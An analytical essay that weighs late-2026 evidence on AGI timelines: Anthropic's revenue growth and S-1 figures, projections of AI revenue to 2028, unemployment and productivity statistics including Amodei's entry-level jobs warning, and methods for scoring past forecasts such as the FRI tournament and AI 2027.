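Comparisons between companies can also mix gross and net reporting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, gross reporting counts $100 as revenue and $20 as a cost, while net reporting counts $80 as revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If they kept a hypothetical 20%, the choice of method would change Anthropic's total by about 10%. That matters for ranking two companies, but it is small compared with Anthropic's growth.

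A more common worry is that money circulating between AI companies and their investors inflates revenue. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their cloud services. This spending is revenue for the cloud companies but a cost for Anthropic. Anthropic's own revenue is inflated only if its customers pay with money that came from AI investors, as a start-up living on venture capital might. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August forecast made the broader complaint that much of 2026's AI revenue comes from corporate trials and vendor-financed deals.

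Trials alone can't explain the growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Some of them may still be start-ups spending investors' money.

### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Anthropic's listing documents are the best public record of an AI company's revenue, although the 2026 figures are unaudited. The first-quarter figure below is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure.

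| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4x |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5x |

The company's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but growth has slowed. The latest quarter's growth was 4.6x when annualized. October's jump in the run-rate annualizes to nearly 5x, but comparing October's run-rate with the summer quarter's revenue gives only about 3x. A fair estimate of the current pace is therefore 3x to 5x a year. The company warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

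This growth doesn't depend on Anthropic selling far below cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per dollar of compute costs rose from about 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributes mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

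The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, though the top five still provide about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September, so its revenue was about $13 million a year per employee. In the fourth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, some panelists attributed high AI valuations to a bubble, while others expected agents to let companies raise revenue dramatically without hiring more people. Anthropic's results so far fit the second explanation better, although they can't show that its share price is reasonable.

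### Both sides forecast too little

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue run-rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic alone has since reached $81 billion, so a reasonable estimate for the two companies at the end of the year is about $150 billion, 1.7 times the superforecasters' figure.

*AI 2027*'s revenue projection was too low by the same factor. The scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumed that the leading company's revenue would roughly triple each year. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* used the same growth rate and concluded that AI companies' revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. They will probably reach that level in 2027.

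Almost everyone's revenue forecasts were therefore too low, and the results give little reason to prefer insiders to generalists. Todd may be an exception, since his median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026 could turn out too high.

Superforecasters gave a 33% chance that deep-learning revenue would double every two years, but this conditional-trees question now looks too easy. Doubling every two years requires growth of only 41% a year, and Anthropic's revenue grew as much in one year as it would in seven at that pace. Total deep-learning revenue has grown more slowly than Anthropic's because it includes older businesses such as advertising, but a "yes" would still surprise few people on either side now.

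### From revenue to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has tried to use revenue to forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) set revenue aside, partly because it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. By August 2026, the group was using revenue alongside time horizons and coding uplift, giving uplift the most weight.

The AI Futures Project first fits a curve relating the leading company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters then project the score forward. It has been rising about 15 points a year, which would mean tenfold revenue growth a year, but they expect a slowdown and use 5x to 7x as the current rate. Finally, they guess how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an AC, and find the date when projected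 revenue reaches that amount.

Daniel Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave about the same date, and his overall median was November 2027. Growth of 5x to 7x a year would take Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to between $430 billion and $610 billion by then, so he was in effect expecting an AC when revenue was roughly in that range. At 3x a year, Anthropic would not reach $500 billion until mid-2028.

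Revenue and capability appear to be linked over a full year. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold while the best ECI score rose by about 15 points. But the link does not hold over shorter periods. Revenue growth fell from 2.4x to 1.5x a quarter with no matching slowdown in capability, and METR found in an assessment that ended in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to unpopular Opus models, concerns about data retention with Fable, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and perhaps the season. These likely causes had little to do with how close Anthropic was to automating its research. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's figures are consistent with that so far. A company can lose customers to a competitor while both companies' models improve, so combined revenue is a better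 indicator than the leader's alone. But another reader of the August forecast pointed out that if several companies have equally good models, competition can hold prices down however capable the models become.

The last step, from revenue to an AC, is the weakest because no company has ever had an AC, and $500 billion of sales does not in itself make human programmers unnecessary. But because growth is fast, misjudging the required revenue by a factor of ten moves the date by only 14 to 17 months at the group's growth rates. At 3x a year, the shift would be 25 months.

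The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, and the group admits that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. None of the simple extrapolations listed in Lifland and colleagues' November update uses revenue. Revenue is more useful for checking how much paid work AI is doing than for predicting when an AC will arrive.

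### Where revenue could be at the end of 2028

The table starts from combined revenue of $150 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026. It compares the result two years later with rough present-day totals of $1.4 trillion for world software spending and $30 trillion for white-collar pay. The pay figure assumes that workers receive half of the world's output of about $120 trillion, and that half of that goes to office and professional workers.

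| Growth per year | Combined run-rate, end of 2028 | Compared with software spending | Compared with white-collar pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | $300 billion | 21% | 1% |
| 2x | $600 billion | 43% | 2% |
| 3x | $1.35 trillion | 96% | 4.5% |
| 5x | $3.75 trillion | 270% | 12.5% |

Growth normally slows as a company gets bigger. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes an analysis finding that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If the two AI companies follow that pattern from a starting pace of 3x to 4.6x a year, their revenue will reach between $0.7 trillion and $1.4 trillion by the end of 2028. The analysis covered companies with revenue above $50 million, so the pattern may not hold at thousands of times that size.

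Computing power also limits how fast revenue can grow. At the second quarter's ratio of revenue to compute costs, $3.75 trillion of sales would require spending about $1.8 trillion a year on compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts yearly investment in AI computing infrastructure at hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but Epoch expects further scaling after that to require an economic transformation. Revenue could therefore fall short of the 5x path even if the models were good enough to generate that much.

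Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, nearly all for compute. That averages about $106 billion a year, which would support roughly $220 billion of annual revenue at the same ratio of spending to revenue. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts, but its commitments so far are consistent with being a very successful software company and don't depend on trillions of dollars in revenue either.

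Revenue of about $1.5 trillion or more by the end of 2028 would be too high to fit slow diffusion. Two companies would then be taking in more than the world now spends on software, and much of that money would have to come from what would otherwise be spent on wages. Revenue below about $300 billion would be too low to fit near-term AGI, because sales should be growing faster than 41% a year if AI were within a year or two of doing nearly all office work.

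The probabilities below are judgments and assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Combined run-rate, end of 2028 | Fast view | Slow view | Likelihood ratio | A reader at 10% on the fast view moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $300 billion | 5% | 20% | Slow, 4 to 1 | 3% |
| $300 billion to $1.5 trillion | 65% | 75% | Slow, 1.2 to 1 | 9% |
| Above $1.5 trillion | 30% | 5% | Fast, 6 to 1 | 40% |

The middle row is the most likely result on either view, and it would give us almost no evidence for one over the other. The fast view's probability for the top row is only 30% because compute is limited and because AGI could arrive in 2029 or 2030 even if AI companies hadn't earned that much beforehand.

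### A very useful tool

AI companies could earn high revenue without AGI, and a large part of it could come from software engineering alone. If 30 million software engineers cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, the total is $1.5 trillion a year. A tool that did most of their work could earn hundreds of billions of dollars and still be of little use to a lawyer or a hospital manager. Generalists could accept that outcome without changing their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

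Knowing which occupations the revenue comes from would help distinguish the two views. Suppose the fast view gives a 45% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at least $500 billion a year from work outside software by the end of 2028, and the slow view gives 15%. Reaching that level would favor the fast view by 3 to 1, and missing it would favor the slow view by 1.5 to 1. The companies could pass this test with total revenue far below $1.5 trillion. They would have to publish sales by type of work, which Anthropic's new shareholders have good reason to request.

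### Models that customers can't buy

Low revenue would not rule out the fast view, because a company might keep its best models for its own research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", or have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Chips that run research agents can't serve customers at the same time. Anthropic has also held back a model before, Claude Mythos Preview.

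Anthropic could also afford to hold models back for a while. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its November listing, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover about two years of its existing compute commitments with no revenue, before salaries and other costs. If the chance of revenue below $300 billion under the fast view were 15% instead of 5%, because companies often held models back, revenue that low would favor the slow view by only 1.3 to 1.

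A company's accounts alone may not show whether it is holding models back. If it moved its chips to research, revenue would stall while compute costs kept rising. The same would happen if customers lost interest. Anthropic, for example, can't cancel most of its compute contracts, and some require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Prices would be a better guide, because a company that had moved its chips to research would keep prices high and ration access, whereas one that had lost customers would cut prices or try to rent out spare capacity.

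## Productivity and entry-level employment statistics

If customers start paying for AI out of their wage budgets, official labor statistics should eventually show it. In the best-known prediction of this effect, Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). The prediction has numbers and a deadline of May 2030, but nobody can score it properly because he gave no probability.

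### The path to 10 or 20%

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *'Welcome to the new zero'*). The table shows how it could rise from there to Amodei's range by the deadline. On the steady paths, unemployment rises by the same amount every month. On the late paths, the part above 4% doubles every six months.

| Path | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | May 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
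| Steady, to 10% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Steady, to 20% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 18.1% | 20% |
| Late, to 10% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Late, to 20% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 13.0% | 20% |

Low unemployment at the end of 2028 would rule out the steady paths but not the late path to 10%, on which unemployment at that point would be 4.8%, no higher than in a mild slowdown.

Losing half of entry-level jobs would not be enough to produce Amodei's unemployment figures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that people aged 22 to 25 hold 7.4% of jobs in payroll records from ADP, which pays about one in six US workers. About 57% of those jobs are in the occupations most exposed to AI, so young workers in those occupations hold roughly 4% of all jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would rise by about two percentage points, to 6%.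 Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but unemployment of 10% or more would still require heavy job losses among experienced workers.

Amodei's position has also shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people might do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts these statements with the views of Peter McCrory, who runs economic research at Amodei's company. McCrory wrote in July that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, and that he didn't expect it to do so noticeably within a year.

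### Economists' and panelists' forecasts

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, just under 5%, by an average cost saving of about 15%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the dispute is about the inputs. Acemoglu based them on studies of early chatbots, and an AI that could do most office work would make the share of work AI could take over several times larger.

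The LEAP panel forecast entry-level hiring at the 15 largest technology companies. People with at most a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023, but only about 7% when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in late 2025. For 2040, the median expert forecast 7.8% and the median superforecaster 10%, with neither group expecting a further collapse or a full recovery. Some panelists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so even an outcome that matched the forecasts exactly would be weak evidence about AGI.

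### What the productivity figures measure

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more equipment or because the economy uses workers and equipment better. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures only the second. Ignoring changes in workers' skills,

$$g_{Y/H}=g_{\text{TFP}}+\alpha\,g_{K/H}$$

where *g* is a growth rate, *Y/H* is output per hour, *K/H* is capital per hour and α is capital's share of income. Building data centers therefore raises labor productivity directly, even if the AI in them improves nothing else.

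Labor productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent levels in total factor productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* notes that the two measures also diverged early in the technology boom of the 1990s, before productivity growth fully accelerated. Today's divergence is therefore equally compatible with the start of an AI boom and with no boom at all.

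Falling hours also complicate the productivity data, because they raise output per hour. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent gains come from falling hours and resemble 2009 more than the 1990s, when hours were rising. Hours would also fall if AI were replacing workers, so this doesn't rule out an AI effect. But the US labor force has shrunk for other reasons, including lower immigration and an aging population.

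### How large an AI effect must be to show up

Quarterly productivity growth is very noisy. Newsroom America relays an official rate of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, which means that the three quarters before it averaged only about 1.6%. The calculation below assumes that quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around a known trend, and that quarters are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a boost, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the boost must be about 2.8 standard errors:

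$$\text{smallest detectable boost}\approx2.8\times\frac{2.5}{\sqrt n}=\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

Here *n* is the number of quarters since the boost began.

| Data since the boost began | Smallest boost that would reliably show |
|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 7.0 points a year |
| 1 year | 3.5 points |
| 2 years | 2.5 points |
| 3 years | 2.0 points |
| 5 years | 1.6 points |

A boost of 1.5 points, about the size of the acceleration in the late 1990s, would take five and a half years to detect. This fits the San Francisco Fed's observation that economists recognized that acceleration only when it was well under way. Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 2,500 years to detect.

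AI's effect on productivity so far is probably well below these thresholds. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. If AI cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, output per hour would be about 1.4% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is roughly half a percentage point a year, a quarter of the smallest effect reliably detectable with three years of data.

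Revisions make early readings even less reliable. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the third estimate of a quarter's productivity growth is between 1.1 points lower and 1.4 points higher than the first about 80% of the time. Annual updates then revise the previous five years of output data, so a conclusion about 2028 could still change in 2033.

Some economists use statistical models to try to detect a change in trend sooner. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) estimated a roughly 40% chance that the US was already in a high-growth period. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and the economist Robert Gordon, which Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. A win for Brynjolfsson would be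 very weak evidence for early AGI, because 1.8% is an ordinary rate and nearly three years of the period came before ChatGPT.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Employment data can reveal smaller effects because researchers can compare groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records from a fixed set of firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then tracked employment in each group by age.

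From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not lay off more of them. The declines occurred mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of working alongside it.

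This is the best evidence for the first part of Amodei's warning, but the gap widened by only four points in 11 months and would have to widen almost twice as fast from now on to reach 50% by May 2030. If the warning is read more strictly, to mean that half of the jobs disappear, the relevant figure is the 11% decline.

AI may also have caused only part of the gap. In a version of the analysis that follows firms from 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference shrinks to nine points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers with degrees. They point out that this control may remove some of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey,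 with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points at ADP's firms. The researchers call the patterns descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much AI caused.

The Yale Budget Lab tracks whether the mix of occupations across the whole workforce has changed unusually since ChatGPT's release. In October 2025, after 33 months of data, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* described the labor market as broadly stable. The lab's 2026 work again found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because a 19% shortfall among workers who hold 4% of jobs is less than 1% of total employment, and the monthly household survey that the lab uses has too few young workers in each occupation to detect it.

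Danish data are harder to reconcile with an AI explanation. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared changes among workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that didn't. The updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), rules out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The null result also holds for early-career jobs.

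Employment has weakened for young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, much as it has for young Americans. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, this happened whether or not their employer encouraged AI use, which suggests a cause other than AI. By contrast, a US study of résumés and job postings by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. Firms choose whether to adopt or encourage AI, so neither comparison is as reliable as an experiment. The Danish result also covers only the first two years, before coding agents were common.

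### Interest rates and over-hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Both could have reduced hiring in the jobs that researchers now call exposed to AI. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings for those occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT.

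Over-hiring explains the early part of the decline fairly well. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom and returned the two groups to their old relative positions by November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there. The other 17 points came later, and they remain when the researchers exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

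Interest rates are harder to rule out. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them changes the 18-point estimate by only a tenth of a point, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilized and fell. But the sensitivity measure comes from other economists' research on interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs in 2022. Remote work is another possible explanation, and one study finds that it accounts for the decline in junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and his coauthors find that it doesn't in their data.

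Interest rates may soon confound the evidence again. Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that the Fed is widely expected to raise its main rate to about 4.1% on December 9, its second increase since September. If hiring of young people weakens in 2027, AI and higher interest rates will both be plausible causes.

### The figures for late 2026

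US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell. Workers were leaving the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). With so few new workers, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Counting that million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%, so the smaller labor force does not conceal job losses on the scale Amodei described.

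The labor market is nevertheless bad for people without a job. About 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, which Lichtenberg reports is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. A market like this hurts new graduates whether or not AI caused it.

It is easier to detect AI replacing workers in single occupations than in national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that, in ADP's records, employment has fallen substantially among the youngest software developers and customer service workers but has risen among the youngest home health aides, whose work is much less exposed to AI. But monthly measures can swing a lot. The gap in job postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September, according to the *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), a monthly report from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs.

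### What calm statistics should change

Todd notes that most forecasters on both sides expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Even while arguing for short timelines, he wrote that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while. The lack of a large effect in 2026 should therefore barely change anyone's timelines.

It barely counts against Amodei's warning either. Someone who gave the warning a 50% chance of coming true, spread evenly over the four years from May 2026, would have assigned only about 6 percentage points to the period before the end of November. If it hasn't come true by then, the evidence favors the view that it was impossible over that person's view by 1.07 to 1.

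The longer calm continues, the more informative it will become. In the next table, "calm" means that unemployment has stayed below 6% and that productivity growth has not averaged 4% or more over any two years. The probabilities are judgments and assume no deliberate slowdown. The slow view's probabilities also fall over time, because an ordinary recession could push unemployment above 6%.

| Calm lasts through | Fast view | Slow view | Favors slow view by | Reader at 10% on fast view | Reader at 50% |
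|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 93% | 96% | 1.03 to 1 | 9.7% | 49% |
| 2027 | 80% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 9% | 47% |
| 2028 | 60% | 85% | 1.4 to 1 | 7% | 41% |
| 2029 | 35% | 80% | 2.3 to 1 | 5% | 30% |

Each row replaces the one above it, so generalists who use the economy as evidence against AGI by 2030 will have little to cite before about 2029.

Dramatic changes would be much stronger evidence if a recession couldn't explain them. In a recession, output falls as unemployment rises. In Amodei's scenario both rise, with the economy growing 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. Even a much smaller version of that combination would be very hard to explain without AI.

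| Result | Fast view | Slow view | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall among young exposed workers is at least 35% at the end of 2028 | 40% | 20% | Fast, 2 to 1 | Slow, 1.3 to 1 |
| Productivity growth averages at least 4.5% a year over 2028 and 2029 | 25% | 3% | Fast, 8 to 1 | Slow, 1.3 to 1 |
| By the end of 2029, unemployment rises two points within a year in which output grows at least 3% | 20% | 2% | Fast, 10 to 1 | Slow, 1.2 to 1 |

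The first threshold is slightly above 30%, the level the recent trend would reach. The second is 2.5 points above a normal rate of about 2%, and 2.5 points is the smallest boost that two years of data can reliably show.

### Research could be automated first

Many insiders would say that even these probabilities overstate the near-term economic effects. AI research employs so few people that national payroll data would not visibly change if AI took over all the work of Anthropic's few thousand employees. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and could build a far more general system within a year or so. Customers would still need time to adopt that system, and statisticians would need more time to measure the result, so AGI could exist while unemployment was still 4%. McCrory, who sees no effect on jobs so far, accepts that in standard economic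 models, AI that automates innovation could eventually produce explosive growth.

The objection is sound, which is why the fast view is assigned a 60% chance of calm statistics through 2028. But if the economy is such a weak indicator of how close AGI is, insiders can't treat the hiring gap among young workers as an early sign of it. Employment statistics can still count against Amodei's warning, because it was a prediction about jobs.

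The argument also weakens with time. A company might keep a system to itself for a year, but LEAP's AGI must be on sale at an affordable price. If such a system had been available for several years and productivity had not changed, that would be strong evidence for slow diffusion, but it would not show that the insiders had been wrong about when AGI would arrive.

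## Scoring forecasts made by panels and scenarios

Until about 2029, labor and productivity statistics will provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive, but many shorter forecasts about AI are already due. Whoever forecast the last few years best deserves more trust about AGI only if the scoring is fair and there is reason to think that accuracy over one to three years carries over to a date twenty years away.

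### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
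|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

Calibration and direction of error also need separate checks. A forecaster is calibrated if about 20% of the events to which she gives a 20% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Squaring errors removes their direction, so someone who underestimates progress in AI and overestimates it in clean energy can have the same score as someone who makes the opposite mistakes.

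A fair comparison takes many questions. Suppose each event has a 25% chance of happening, and the two forecasters in the table always say 10% and 25%. The second forecaster's score is better by only 0.0225 per question on average, but on any single question it is either about 0.25 better or about 0.05 worse. An 80% chance of detecting her advantage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 260 independent questions.

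Real contests have the same problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of AI bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so luck alone would usually produce a gap at least that large. Confirming an edge that small would take over a thousand times as many questions. In three earlier rounds, the professionals had statistically significant leads of 11 to 20 points.

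### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament ran from June to October, with 169 participants and 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

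technicalities and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, separate three claims that people often run together: that top forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models and that they beat experts. The tournament supports only the claim about the public, whose members scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend.

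The two groups differed in accuracy on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three language-model benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
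| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, superforecasters more so. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts, which is right only if the questions were independent. But language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four questions.

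At least part of the experts' better score on AI could come from a general tendency to expect more from technology. They expected more than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped their accuracy on AI and hurt it on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

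### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analyzed the 421 responses together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040, which made them much more optimistic than the LEAP panel.

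| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
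| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even from the correct base of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have produced at most about $19 billion.

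In the same survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

This is evidence against simply trusting the most optimistic forecasters, but it doesn't show that the generalists are right, because about four-fifths of the later group still expected human-level AI by 2040, years before the superforecasters' median date.

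### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a story with dates, so it has no probabilities to put into a Brier score. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, instead estimated how fast reality was moving through their scenario. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the scenario took to reach the actual value}}{\text{time reality took to reach it}}$$

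For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, and OpenAI did in October. OpenAI therefore took about six months to make a gain that took a little over two months in the scenario, which is about 0.4 times the scenario's pace.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July they raised their estimate to about 75%. The February figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories gave 58 to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven had averaged 95%, the other eight would have averaged about 57%. The forecasters reasonably preferred the lower figures, since their main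 uncertainty is what a given amount of computing power will achieve.

Other choices affect the result as much. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times when measured against the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. For the August regrading, Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which had been far too high. They estimated progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace, depending on the metrics and the averaging method.

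The lowest grade in February was for AI's uplift to software research, at 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting uplift rather than slower growth since. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures aren't identical, but such a large change in nine months is as much evidence of how poorly anyone can measure uplift as of how accurate the forecast is.

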